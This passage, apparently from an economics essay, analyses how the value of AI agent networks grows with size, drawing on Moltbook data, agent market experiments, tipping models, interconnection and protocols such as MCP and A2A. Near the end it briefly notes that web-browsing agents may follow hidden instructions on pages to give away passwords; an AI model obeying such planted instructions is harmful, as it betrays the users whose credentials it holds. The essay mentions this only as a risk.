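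The *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* assumes the quadratic law and reports strongly increasing returns from connecting agents, but its own numbers imply a much weaker effect. The model starts with 149.5 million agents in a working population of 770 million and adds 5 million agents a year. With its network coefficient of 0.07, connections raise output by 0.3 per cent at the start and 0.7 per cent after 20 years, which is too small to make much difference even under the quadratic law.

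### Competition for scarce resources

Agents also compete for resources that don't grow with their number, such as charging points and radio channels. If a resource can serve C agents at a time, its total value levels off once C agents are using it. Adding more agents then lowers the average value per agent, even if they coordinate perfectly.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents running on small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents saw how many had tried to use the resource in recent rounds but did not know its capacity. Johnson measured overload, the share of rounds in which too many agents tried at once. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded it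 more often than the simplest agents did. When it could serve more than that, they overloaded it less often.

Agents that react to the same information can move together. The variance of demand grows in proportion to N if N agents decide independently, but can grow with N² if they act as a herd. In Johnson's units, a herd of seven produces a variance of up to 49, compared with 19 for separate groups of three, three and one.

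The experiment supports the paper's title less well than this argument does. The simplest "agents" were coin flips that Johnson set to use the resource with probability C/N, which in effect built in knowledge of the capacity that the language models lacked. The overload measure also ignores wasted capacity, so a population that never used the resource would get a perfect score. When the resource could serve only one agent, it was overloaded 91.5 per cent of the time, and some agents won 84.2 per cent of rounds. Most of those wins must have come from staying away from the overloaded resource, which counted as a win, rather than from using it. Johnson does cite tests of the same game in which larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than small ones.

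The turning point stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents, so the ratio of capacity to agents seems to matter more than the number of agents. It therefore matters whether capacity keeps up as an ecosystem grows, which is usually easier for an operator adding computing power than for a city adding junctions.

### Moltbook, an open population

Moltbook is far larger than any of these simulations. By February 2026 it had over two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), but most did very little. In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found only about 121,000 agents that had posted anything.

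Those agents could have formed about 14.6 billion links, counting each direction separately. The researchers observed 1.15 million, or roughly one in 12,700, which is an average of nine or ten per agent. The quadratic law would give all 14.6 billion the same value. Few of the links that did exist were mutual, and agents rarely behaved like people on similar platforms:

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
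|---|---|---|
| Links that run in both directions | 3.3% | 22–60% |
| Authors who comment under their own posts | 8.6% | 30–40% |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% |

Moltbook's own filters flagged 10.0 per cent of posts and 1.1 per cent of comments as spam, but far more of the content was of doubtful use. About 60 per cent of posts received no comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to detect whether each comment supported, disputed or restated the post, and it found no such connection for 64.6 per cent of comments. In 85.6 per cent of discussions, no comment got a reply.

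These patterns largely reflect the agents' instructions. A typical agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and worked through it. Commenting was on the checklist, while voting for good posts was at first only a suggestion, which agents mostly ignored. Activity changed abruptly when the instructions did. In early February, agents wrote 2.2 million comments in one day. About a week later, they wrote fewer than 10,000 a day, while new posts rose to almost 149,000. A plot of interactions against the number of agents would therefore be weak evidence of network effects.

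*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the volume of interaction rises with the number of members much as it does in human networks. But more comments do not necessarily mean more value. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that as a discussion gets longer, its upvotes grow more slowly than its comments. This is only a weak sign of crowding, because so few agents voted.

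None of these studies measured what Moltbook was worth to the agents' owners. The best clue may be that 92.7 per cent of agents with at least five posts or comments were silent for the last two of the 40 days. Owners would probably have kept their agents running if they were getting much out of it, although some may have lost interest in a novelty. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open the possibility that agents socialise in ways that don't resemble human conversation.

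Moltbook shows that connecting agents doesn't by itself give them a reason to deal with one another. Its agents had no budgets and nothing to trade. In *Diagon*, where agents depended on one another for income, mutual trading links were far more common than expected by chance. Moltbook's results are therefore not a sound basis for predicting how a commercial ecosystem would grow.

### An experiment that could measure the elasticity

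A researcher could combine parts of these studies to measure how an ecosystem's value grows with its size. Each owner would have one agent, a budget and a supply of tasks. The researcher would assign agents at random to closed markets of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 members, with ten markets of each size. The researcher would need to vary the size of whole markets because, if only a few buyers could reach more sellers, they would get the extra choice without the crowding that would follow if everyone could.

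The mix of models and skills, the number of tasks per agent and each agent's computing budget would stay the same at every size. Any scarce resource would grow in proportion to the number of agents. Agents could do their own tasks, unlike in *Diagon*, so they would trade only when they expected to gain. They would not see which models their partners ran on, because knowing this can split a market. The trading rules would also stay fixed, whereas *Artificial Institutions* (2026) changed the rules and kept four buyers and four sellers with fixed values. Repeating the experiment under a second set of rules would show whether the growth law depends on the rules.

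The researcher would record completed trades, the number of partners each agent contacted, and surplus. Surplus is the value of finished work minus all computing costs, including those of searching, bargaining and checking. Payments between agents cancel out. The total value of the network, V(n), is the surplus of the connected agents minus the surplus the same agents produce when working alone.

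The slope of log V(n) against log n is the elasticity. Between 10 and 1,000 members, it would average 2 under the quadratic law, about 1.24 under the n log n law and 1 under the linear law. Value per member would rise about a hundredfold, threefold or not at all, respectively. Average wealth in *Diagon* varied by about 6 per cent between repeated runs, so if surplus is similarly stable, ten markets of each size should be enough to distinguish the three laws. The researcher should also calculate the slope between neighbouring sizes, because the elasticity may start near 2 and fall towards 1 as markets fill up.

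With random assignment, if the values of different partners add up, total value will grow quadratically however unequal the partners are, as in a network that people join in random order. To avoid this, in a second version of the experiment the researcher would run the markets of 1,000 first, see who trades with whom, and build the smaller markets from groups that traded heavily with one another. This imitates a network that the most useful partners join first. The elasticity of a real network should lie between the two results.

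A third version could make a tenth of the agents dishonest, roughly the share of spam among Moltbook's posts, to test whether fraud does more damage in large markets. To save money, the researcher could copy a method from *Diagon*, which stores finished work and reuses it when an agent with the same set-up gets the same task. Most of the remaining cost would come from agents finding, judging and bargaining with one another, which is the behaviour the researcher needs to observe.

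## Models of when a market tips to one network

Even a precise measurement of how an ecosystem's value grows wouldn't settle whether one network ends up with all the users, because that also depends on which network suits each person and which one they expect others to choose. In the 1980s, economists modelled how these factors combine, usually with telephones, computers and typewriters as examples. In their models, the way value grows with the number of users matters a great deal but rarely decides the outcome alone.

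### Expectations and accidents

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models firms that sell rival versions of a product with a network effect. Buyers choose before they know how large each network will become, so they act on their expectations. An outcome is an equilibrium only if those expectations prove correct.

When all the products work together, the model has a single equilibrium, in which the firms share the market equally. When they don't, an equal split is still an equilibrium, but there may be others in which some firms sell nothing. Suppose everyone expects one firm to attract all the users. If that firm's sales are z, and the most any buyer would pay for a product with no other users is A above its production cost, then another firm can charge at most A − z above that cost. (The model's units make money and sales comparable.) If z is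 at least A, the other firms can't make a profit and stay out, as buyers expected. This happens when v(A) ≥ A, where v(n) is the extra amount that buyers will pay to belong to a network of n users.

Katz and Shapiro assumed that each new user adds less to the network's value for each member than the one before, so a monopoly can arise even if total value grows more slowly than the quadratic law predicts. The monopolist might earn more if it had a competitor. Buyers know that a monopolist will charge a high price and attract fewer users, so they expect a small network and will pay less to join it.

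Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied what happens when a better network appears after many people have joined an old one. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, cites their work for the result that users may switch too slowly or too readily. They switch too slowly if everyone waits for someone else to go first, because the first to leave would have almost nobody to deal with. They switch too readily if those who leave ignore the loss to those who stay.

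Chance can also decide which network wins. In Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), users arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each user of a technology makes it more valuable to later users. Suppose users value their preferred technology by 10 more than the other, and each earlier user adds 1 to a technology's value. At first, people follow their own preferences, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random with each new user. Once either technology is 11 users ahead, everyone who arrives chooses it, even those who prefer the other. On average, it takes 121 users for one technology to reach that lead.

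An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would win, but not which one. Arthur also found that both technologies can survive if the benefit of having more users levels off. In the example, if earlier users never add more than 8 to either technology's value, no lead can outweigh a preference worth 10. Users in this model look only at past choices. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur warned that lock-in may get worse when users also try to anticipate later choices.

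The winner may be the worse product. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which its designer arranged to stop early typewriters from jamming. However, Klemperer notes that Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the details of that case, so it is uncertain how often markets settle on the worse product.

### A model of two networks

A simple model can connect this theory to the growth laws. Suppose two unconnected agent ecosystems, A and B, charge the same price, and each of N users (the agents' owners) joins one. The users are spread evenly by taste along a line from 0 to 1, with the user who most prefers A at 0 and the user who most prefers B at 1. A user at position y loses ty by joining A and t(1 − y) by joining B, so t measures the strength of tastes. *Exploring Network Economics* (Chiu and Ng, 2011) traces this description of tastes to the economist Harold Hotelling,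 who imagined bathers spread along a beach with two ice-cream stands.

Let v(x) be the value to each member of a network with a share x of the users. If A has a share x, its members are the users between 0 and x. The borderline user, at position x, compares v(x) − tx from A with v(1 − x) − t(1 − x) from B. The advantage of A to this user is

D(x) = v(x) − v(1 − x) − t(2x − 1)

A gains users when D(x) is positive and loses them when it is negative.

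At an even split, D is zero. Now suppose A happens to gain a small extra share, e. Member value rises by v′(1/2)e in A and falls by the same amount in B, which makes A more attractive by 2v′(1/2)e. But the new borderline user is closer to B's end of the line, which makes A less attractive by 2te. Users drift back to an even split if the second effect is larger, so the split is stable when

v′(1/2) < t

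At the other extreme, suppose A has everyone. The user most tempted to leave is B's keenest fan, at position 1, who gets v(1) − t from A and would get v(0) from an empty B. If this user stays, everyone else does too, so A's dominance can persist when

v(1) − v(0) ≥ t

An even split is stable depending on how steeply the value to each member rises at half the market, while dominance is stable depending on how much that value rises from an empty network to a full one. If value climbs quickly and then flattens, the total rise can be large even though the slope at half the market is gentle. Both outcomes are then stable, and the market stays at whichever it reaches first.

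### What each growth law implies

With t set to 1, the three main growth laws give very different results:

| Member value v(x) | v′(1/2) | The even split is stable | Dominance can persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic law: 0.001Nx | 0.001N | below N = 1,000 | from N = 1,000 |
| n log n law: 0.3 ln(1 + Nx) | 0.6N/(N + 2) | at any N | from about N = 27 |
| Saturating member value: 2(1 − exp(−Nx/100)) | (N/50) exp(−N/200) | below about N = 72 and above about 431 | from about N = 69 |

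Under the quadratic law, a market with more than 1,000 users tips, as any small lead grows until one network has everyone. In a smaller market, users' tastes outweigh the advantage of a larger network, and the networks share the users equally. Market size alone therefore causes tipping, because each additional user widens the gap in value between a larger network and a smaller one.

When member value is logarithmic, the larger network's advantage depends on the ratio of the two networks' sizes. A 60–40 lead is worth about 0.12 to a member of the larger network, whether the market has a thousand users or a million. The borderline user at that split prefers the smaller network by 0.2, which outweighs the lead, so users drift back. The slope at an even split never reaches 0.6, so the split is stable at any size. But the gap in value between a full network and an empty one keeps growing with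 the market, and passes 1 at about 27 users. Above that size, the outcome depends on how the networks start: two that start together will coexist, but one that starts alone can keep the whole market.

When member value saturates, the slope rises and then falls as the market grows. In a market of 200 users, a network with half the market is worth 1.26 to a member and one with the whole market is worth 1.73, so joining the larger network is worthwhile even for someone who somewhat prefers the smaller one. In a market of 1,000, the values are 1.987 and 2.000, so hardly anyone would give up their preferred network for the difference. An even split is therefore unstable only in medium-sized markets.

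But markets usually start small. A market that grows gradually from 50 users to 10,000 passes through the unstable range and probably tips on the way. It can then stay tipped, because the first member to join an empty rival gains nothing. If the two networks had started with 5,000 users each, they would have coexisted. So a single network can win even if the value to each member eventually levels off.

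The exact thresholds depend on constants chosen for illustration. If the 0.3 in the logarithmic case were 0.6, the even split would become unstable just above 10 users. If tastes were twice as strong, at t = 2, the quadratic threshold would double to 2,000, logarithmic dominance would need about 785 users, and saturating member value could never cause tipping, since a network could offer at most 2. With either change, as the number of users grows, the pressure to tip still increases without limit under the quadratic law, approaches a fixed level under n log n, and eventually fades away when member value saturates.

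### How hard it is to dislodge a winner

Stable dominance means only that no user wants to leave alone. A group might gain by leaving together, and the challenger could also offer a discount. To attract its keenest fan from a network that has everyone, an empty challenger must offer a discount of v(1) − v(0) − t. The necessary discount shrinks as users arrive, and disappears once the challenger has enough of them. For a market of 10,000 users, with t = 1:

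| Growth law | Discount needed to win the first user | Users needed to grow without a discount |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 9.0 | 5,000 |
| n log n | 1.8 | about 460 |
| Saturating member value | 1.0 | about 71 |

If the challenger gave the full first-user discount to everyone it needed, it would spend 45,000 under the quadratic law, about 810 under n log n and 71 with saturating member value. A well-funded challenger might therefore afford to overturn an early lead in the last two cases. As the market grows, the challenger still needs about 4.6 per cent of the market under n log n. With saturating member value, it still needs only about 70 users, so dominance is easier to overturn in a larger market.

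In practice, expectations may protect a dominant firm even when the calculations favour a challenger. In Klemperer's example, if everyone believes Microsoft could win back any customers it lost, they will keep choosing it, even if it never offers the best product or a low price. A challenger's discount also has to reach early users, who matter most because others follow them. Firms often charge low prices at first to win these users.

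Users can find it hard to coordinate a move to another network even when each of them could easily leave. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) gives the example of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, which earned about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees. It had no ratings and didn't require an account, so each user could easily leave, but buyers and sellers who don't know one another can't agree to move together. People who hold video meetings on Zoom already know one another and can agree to try something else.

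The same distinction should apply to agents. A company whose purchasing agent deals with ten regular suppliers could arrange for all of them to move to another network. An AI travel agent that searches for unfamiliar hotels can't do this, so a network that mainly connects strangers would probably be harder to displace.

Switching costs make the existing division of the market more persistent. If a user loses k by leaving A, A can keep the whole market as long as v(1) − v(0) + k is at least t. When value grows logarithmically and k is 0.5, dominance could persist from about 5 users instead of 27. But switching costs can also preserve an even split that would otherwise break down, because users of the slightly smaller network have too little reason to leave. Agents that make switching easier could therefore help to break up a monopoly or to create one.

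### When total value levels off

In the saturating case above, the value to each member levels off as the network grows. If total value levels off instead, each member gets less value from a larger network, which works against tipping.

Suppose each ecosystem has a fixed stock of something its agents need, such as computing power, so each new member leaves less for the others. In the model, users then move to the less crowded network, so the even split is stable (v′(1/2) is negative) and neither network can stay dominant (v(1) is below v(0)). This works only if each network has its own stock, because switching doesn't reduce the crowding users face when both networks depend on the same charging points or radio channels.

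Nobody chooses to join an agent team, so whether the market tips to one company depends on whether a company with many agents can outperform a rival with few. If a team's output has a ceiling, the smaller rival nearly matches the larger company. For example, when voting agents' answers have a correlation of 0.5, a team of 10 provides 91 per cent as much information as a team of 1,000.

Speed gives a similar result when part of a job has to be done in sequence. If that part is 5 per cent of the job, 50 agents work about 74 per cent as fast as 1,000. Work made up of separate jobs has no such limit on speed, but the larger team costs 20 times as much for 20 times the output, so each job costs the same.

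A small lead in quality or speed can still be decisive in some markets. If two companies race to exploit the same mistake in share prices, the faster one may take the whole profit even if it is only 1 per cent faster. The profit then depends on which company is first, and a ceiling on output doesn't protect the slower one.

### Interconnection and multi-homing

Full interconnection removes the network effect as a cause of tipping under every growth law. If the members of A and B can all deal with one another, both networks offer v(1), whatever their shares. The borderline user then compares v(1) − tx with v(1) − t(1 − x). The v(1) terms cancel, so the two are equal only at x = 1/2. Katz and Shapiro reached the same result in a model where firms choose how much to sell, and found that making all products compatible raises total sales. A dominant firm might not agree to connect, however.

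A partial link between the networks also raises the threshold for tipping. Suppose members of each network can reach a fraction θ of the other's members. Under the quadratic law, this multiplies the larger network's advantage by 1 − θ, so the even split no longer holds above 1,000/(1 − θ) users. If θ is nine-tenths, the threshold rises from 1,000 to 10,000 users. If the market keeps growing, the link may only delay tipping.

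Under n log n, dominance can't persist at any size if a link gives users of other networks access to just 4 per cent of the dominant network's members, and the market returns to an even split. Someone who joins an otherwise empty network can reach θN users through the link, compared with N on the dominant network. In a large market, the difference in value is about 0.3 ln(1/θ), which is below 1 if θ is more than about 3.6 per cent.

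Multi-homing has much the same effect. If a fraction m of users join both networks, everyone can reach them from either, so m takes the place of θ in these calculations. If half of all users belong to both, the quadratic threshold doubles to 2,000. If value grows as n log n, having 4 per cent of users on both networks is again enough to prevent lasting dominance.

However, these users may have little reason to stay on the smaller network, B. If everyone else has joined A, its members can reach everybody without B. People will keep using B only if it costs them almost nothing or offers something A doesn't, such as lower fees. A dominant network can also discourage multi-homing by demanding exclusivity, perhaps in return for a discount.

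### Concentration without a network effect

One company can also win a market because its product is better or cheaper. Suppose A and B are fully interconnected, but A's product is worth q more to every user. The borderline user now satisfies v(1) + q − tx = v(1) − t(1 − x), which gives

x = 1/2 + q/(2t)

With t = 1, an advantage of 0.5 gives A three-quarters of the market, and an advantage of 1 gives it the whole market. Linking the networks doesn't change these shares, because users aren't choosing A for its members.

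Learning from usage data can create such an advantage. Hagiu distinguishes between learning across users and learning within one user's account. An AI company learns across users when, for example, it uses customers' corrections to improve its agent for everyone. More users then bring more data, which improves the product and attracts more users, in a loop that resembles a network effect. With learning within an account, an agent gets better at serving one company as it learns how that company works. This makes the company reluctant to switch but doesn't improve the product for others. Hagiu gives the example that businesses with customised language models may find it hard to take what the model has learned to another provider.

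Learning from user data differs from an ordinary network effect because data from past users can be as useful as data from current ones. A telephone network is worthless if everyone leaves, but a search engine still benefits from much of the data it collected from people who no longer use it. A new customer can also benefit from this data without guessing what other customers will do next.

A rival may find it easier to match an incumbent's data than to attract as many members. Hagiu points out that rivals can buy data, use public data sets and open-source models, or write better algorithms. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, conclude that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in. Hagiu and Wright (2023) show in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* that the shape of the learning curve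 also matters. If an agent learns most of what it needs from its first million tasks, a rival agent that has done a million will be nearly as good as one that has done a hundred million. If agents keep learning something valuable from rare cases, the larger company's lead may last.

Large fixed costs can concentrate a market too. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model. A developer with 10 million customers must recover $100 from each, and one with 100 million must recover only $10. If the larger developer passes on the $90 difference, the effect is the same as offering a product worth $90 more. It can take the whole market if no customer's preference for the smaller developer's model is worth as much as $90. Chiu and Ng warn that people sometimes mistake such economies of scale for network effects. Economies of scale lower the cost of supplying a customer, while a network effect raises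 what the customer will pay.

Fixed costs also limit the number of firms. If customers together pay $5 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $1 billion a year on training, at most five developers can break even. Network effects impose no such limit in Katz and Shapiro's model, where an equilibrium with the market split equally exists for any number of firms. A concentrated AI market is therefore not, by itself, evidence that connected agents become more valuable as their number grows.

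### Can agents fill an empty network?

In all these models, a challenger struggles because its network starts empty. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI agents greatly reduce this problem. A new marketplace used to need many people to write listings, recruit sellers and answer messages before it was useful. Agents can do most of that work at very little cost, and they can also produce the goods when those are digital.

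Agents make it easier for sellers of physical goods and services to use several platforms at once. For example, an agent can copy a host's listing to a new holiday rental site, keep the calendars matching and handle messages from both sites. A traveller's agent can search every site and recommend the best offer, so the traveller doesn't need to care which site is largest. Agents can also take over much of the tedious work of switching systems, such as moving payroll records and running the old and new systems side by side until the new one works.

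How much this helps depends on the growth law. In the earlier market of 10,000 users, all on A, B could fill its network with agents that are as useful to deal with as A's members. To win its first user without a discount, B would need about 9,000 of these agents under the quadratic law, 360 under n log n and 70 with saturating member value. The incumbent can add agents too, but under n log n this doesn't protect it. If both networks add the same 10,000 agents, A's advantage to a member falls from 2.8 to 0.2, and the users who most prefer B switch to it. Under the quadratic law, A's advantage stays at 10.

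These figures assume the added agents are worth dealing with. Catalini and colleagues separate the total amount of activity on a network, N, from the part that users can trust to be genuine and useful, ρN. Agents can easily increase N, but may leave ρN unchanged if they do very little, like most of those on Moltbook. If only one added agent in ten is useful, B needs ten times as many. If the agents all offer the same thing, even a very large number may not be enough.

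Too many agents can also drive people away. Catalini and colleagues expect fake reviews and misleading listings to make it harder to find good partners, so a network could lose value as activity rises. They think this would be worse than ordinary spam because agents built on the same models could exploit the same weaknesses in a ranking system. The best contributors might then leave, which would lower ρ further.

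The argument that agents can easily rebuild a network has three main exceptions. The first is real capacity. An agent can copy the listing for a flat, but it can't create another flat. If one network had exclusive contracts with most hosts, its rivals would still have too few rooms. Without such contracts, agents make it easier for hosts to list their rooms on every network, so scarce capacity protects an incumbent only if it is hard to move to a rival network.

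Another exception is a verified history. A marketplace that has settled thousands of disputes can recognise fraud more quickly than a new one, and each new case improves its records. This could matter a lot for agents that deal with strangers. If only the incumbent has the records that make strangers easy to check, it offers a better service even when a rival has as many members. Interconnection wouldn't remove this advantage unless the networks also shared their records.

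The last exception is a network whose value depends on shared norms or on people accepting it as legitimate. Anyone can copy Bitcoin's software and public ledger, but the copies are worth far less because people still treat the original as the real one. Catalini and colleagues consider this the strongest protection. This protection seems to matter less for a marketplace where agents compare prices and delivery times than for a currency or community, because a buyer's agent has little reason to care which marketplace people regard as the original.

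The argument also assumes that incumbents let outside agents in. Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to resist by limiting automated access and demanding proof that a person is present. Users can take an agent to any platform if the law treats it as their representative, but if the law treats it as an unwanted bot, platforms can shut it out and much of the predicted fall in switching and multi-homing costs won't happen.

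## Who gains when two agent networks connect

Full interconnection would keep any network from winning just by being the largest. But operators have to agree to a link, or at least fail to prevent it, and they don't all gain equally from it.

Count each owner, together with its agents, as one member. If a network of 800 members connects with one of 200, everyone can reach all 1,000 members. Each member gains the value of belonging to a network of 1,000, minus the value of belonging to their original network.

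| Law | Gain per member, large network | Gain per member, small network | Total gain, large side | Total gain, small side | Rise in combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 200 | 800 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 47% |
| n log n | 0.22 | 1.61 | 179 | 322 | 8% |
| Saturating member value | 0.0006 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 54 | 3% |

Each law has its own units, so only the percentages can be compared between rows. The last row uses the saturating curve from the model of tipping, 2(1 − exp(−n/100)), which is still rising a little at 200 members. If member value had already levelled off at that size, neither side would gain much.

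Under the quadratic law, when a network connects with one four times its size, each of its members gains four times as much as each member of the larger network. The two networks therefore gain the same total. This holds for any two sizes, because networks of m and n members each gain mn.

Under the n log n law, the large side gains m ln(1 + n/m), which is always less than n. Even a network of 80,000 members would gain less than 200 units from connecting to a 200-member network, while the small side would gain about 1,200. A modest cost can therefore deter the larger operator. In the original example, if each side had to spend 200 units on security checks before connecting, the large side would lose 21 units and the small side would gain 122. The small network might then have to pay the large one to agree, and a payment of 50 units would leave both better off.

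### Does refusal disprove the quadratic law?

Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly used this arithmetic against Metcalfe. If both sides always gain the same amount, they argued, any two networks should want to connect, whatever their sizes, and all networks would soon merge or link up. But networks have resisted connecting in the past. A century ago, Bell and independent telephone companies often served the same American neighbourhoods, but their subscribers couldn't call one another, and it took about two decades to connect them. In the late 1980s, online services such as CompuServe and Prodigy sold e-mail that reached only their own subscribers. The n log n law seems to explain this reluctance better, because under it the larger network gains less than the smaller one.

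Van Hove replied in 2014 that the argument is flawed. A large network may refuse to connect because a link removes its advantage over a smaller rival, even if its own members would benefit.

Suppose that, in the example, both operators have the same costs, the small one charges just enough to cover them, and users care only about price and the number of people they can reach. Under the quadratic law, the large network is worth 800 to a member and the small one 200, so the large operator can charge 600 more than its rival. With 800 members, it makes a profit of 480,000. Once the networks connect, each is worth 1,000 to a member, and an operator that charges more than its rival loses its customers. The large operator's profit therefore falls to zero, even though the link creates 320,000 units of new value.

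Under n log n, the large operator can charge each member about 1.39 more than its rival can, or 1,109 in total. It would lose all of this by connecting, while its members would gain only 179. A large operator that competes with a small one may therefore refuse to connect under either law.

Van Hove's reply seems right, and it applies to the historical examples too. The telephone companies and e-mail services often competed for the same customers, so their refusals are weak evidence about how value grows. But the reply removes an objection to the quadratic law without providing evidence for it.

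Networks that don't compete would be a better test. For example, a network of hospitals' purchasing agents and a network of hauliers' agents would have no competitive lead to protect. Under the quadratic law, both would gain equally, so neither would need to pay the other. Under n log n, the smaller network would gain more, so it would have to pay about 72 units to split the gain equally. If small networks regularly pay large, non-rival ones more than the costs of connecting, that would be some evidence against the quadratic law.

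### Operators' profits and users' gains

Before the link, the large network was worth 800 to each member, who paid 600 above cost. The small one was worth 200 to each member, who paid only the cost, so users of both networks were left with 200 each. After the link, each user has 1,000. Users gain 800,000 in total, of which 320,000 is new value and 480,000 is money that the large operator used to collect.

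Katz and Shapiro found this conflict between private and social incentives in their 1985 model. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth to society. A small firm counts the customers it takes from a larger rival as a gain, but their switch is not in itself a gain to society.

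Firms can also agree to make their products compatible. Katz and Shapiro found that if such an agreement raises the firms' combined profits by more than it costs, it also benefits society. But firms may reject an agreement that would benefit society, because they ignore the part of the gain that goes to users. In the example, the two operators would jointly turn down a link that makes users much better off.

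A connection fee can make linking profitable for the large operator. Suppose it charges the small network a fee, f, for each of that network's 200 members. The small operator has to pass the fee on, so the large operator can also charge its own members f above cost. It then earns 1,000f in total, so if f is above 480, it earns more than the 480,000 it gets by refusing to connect. At a fee of 800, users are left with 200 each, just as before the link, and the large operator takes all of the new value. Between 480 and 800, both the large operator and the users are better off than without a link. Users would be much better off still with no fee, so a regulator has to consider the price of access as well as whether access exists.

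When no network is ahead, operators have less reason to refuse to connect. If five networks of 200 members connect, the value per member rises from 200 to 1,000 under the quadratic law, and no operator gives up a lead. Smaller networks can also put pressure on a larger one. If three networks have 400, 300 and 300 members and the two smaller ones connect, they form a network of 600, and the largest falls behind unless it joins them. This doesn't work against a network with more than half of all members, because the others combined are still smaller.

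### Walled gardens and shared protocols

Rothschild and colleagues give an early example of an agentic walled garden, where the operator restricts which agents may deal with each other. In March 2025, Meta launched free service agents for businesses with pages on Facebook and Instagram, but only people on Meta's platforms could use them.

Such a restriction lets the operator filter out fraudulent agents, help users find good ones and insure users against an agent's mistakes. But a few dominant operators could take large profits, and people might end up with separate assistants for home and work that can't coordinate. In an open web of agents, assistant agents would work rather like browsers and service agents like websites. The participants would have to agree on standards, though, and somebody would have to provide ways to find agents and check whether they are trustworthy.

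Fraud can make refusing to connect better for users than connecting. Suppose 20 of the small network's 200 members are frauds, and each does a member of the large network 12 times as much harm as an honest partner does good. Under the quadratic law, connecting brings that member 180 units of benefit and 240 of harm. Admitting only the 180 honest members would be better than either refusing or admitting everyone. So an operator mainly worried about fraud should be willing to publish its security conditions and admit any agent that meets them.

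Power can still be concentrated in an open web of agents. Rothschild and colleagues expect paid rankings in walled gardens, and also in an open web if a few services dominate the search for agents. The owner of the leading agent directory could then charge businesses for prominence, much as a search engine does.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents of the same type may work better together, so the larger network might keep some of its advantage after a link. If dealing with an agent of another type is worth a fraction d less, the large network in the example keeps a lead of 600d per member under the quadratic law. A 10 per cent loss would leave it a lead of 60. The size of d in practice is unclear, though agents in the *Diagon* market gained nothing by favouring partners on their own model. As models get better at communicating with one another, d may shrink, unless developers train their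 agents to favour their own type.

Shared protocols reduce the technical part of the problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), developed by Anthropic, standardises how agents connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) covers how agents find one another, prove who they are and exchange messages. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, worry that MCP and A2A could still lead to fragmentation or lock-in because each was developed inside a single company, even though both are open source.

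The companies have since given up some control. In 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and that December Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also operates under the Linux Foundation. These moves make it harder for either company to change a protocol for its own benefit. Marro and Torr also recommend software that translates between protocols, so that agents can still connect if the industry doesn't settle on one.

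It makes sense for AI companies to cooperate on protocols while none of them has a dominant agent ecosystem to protect. A large online shop is in a different position. It can adopt MCP for its own tools and still refuse to deal with another company's shopping agent, because a protocol governs how agents communicate but doesn't oblige a company to accept their requests.

### Connecting without the incumbent's consent

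Marro and Torr argue that AI agents make connecting two services cheap and "effectively unavoidable", even when the incumbent objects. Programmers used to have to write and maintain code that matched one service's data to the other's. A language model can write much of that code, and if a service offers no interface for programs, an agent can click through its website.

Agents have become much better at this. The best success rate that Marro and Torr report on WebArena, which tests how well agents complete tasks on realistic websites, rose from about 9 per cent in 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026. People score about 78 per cent.

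A link that only the small network wants can also work in only one direction, which gives the incumbent a stronger reason to resist it. Suppose agents let the small network's 200 members reach everyone on the large network, but not the reverse. The small network now offers 1,000 partners and the large one only 800, which makes the small network more attractive. The two are equally attractive when the small network's agents can reach three-quarters of the large network's members. This threshold is the same under the quadratic and n log n laws, because under both, equal reach means equal value.

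Online shopping is less one-sided, because a seller on Amazon still makes a sale when an outside agent places the order. The platform may lose advertising revenue, though. Rothschild and colleagues warned in 2025 that businesses that depend on advertising might resist agents, since an agent buying a kettle has no reason to look at the advertisements around it.

The word "unavoidable" is too strong. A person can use almost any website, but an agent may not be able to do so cheaply and reliably if the site is determined to block it. Marro and Torr themselves list several defences. The internet company Cloudflare, for instance, sends suspected AI crawlers into a maze of decoy pages. Sites can also set harder tests to check that visitors are human, although these annoy human visitors too. Agents that get through may leave out important data, break when a page changes, or follow hidden instructions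 to give away passwords.

Marro and Torr are more convincing when they say that agents reduce the cost of connection. Many services stay separate because nobody thinks a link is worth the programming work, and agents could make a large difference in these cases because nobody opposes the link. For example, they could help two charities with old databases exchange records. Where an incumbent actively resists a link, cheaper programming removes only part of the obstacle.

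The gains in competition could also disappear if one provider of agents grows large. Agranat and Gal's *Fueling Concentration* (2025), which Marro and Torr cite, argues that a large enough provider gains bargaining power over other businesses. Suppose one assistant handles 80 per cent of agent-led shopping and another handles 20 per cent. A shop would lose far more sales by refusing the larger one's terms than the smaller one's. The larger assistant's provider could use this bargaining power to get discounts, which would attract more users and strengthen its position further.

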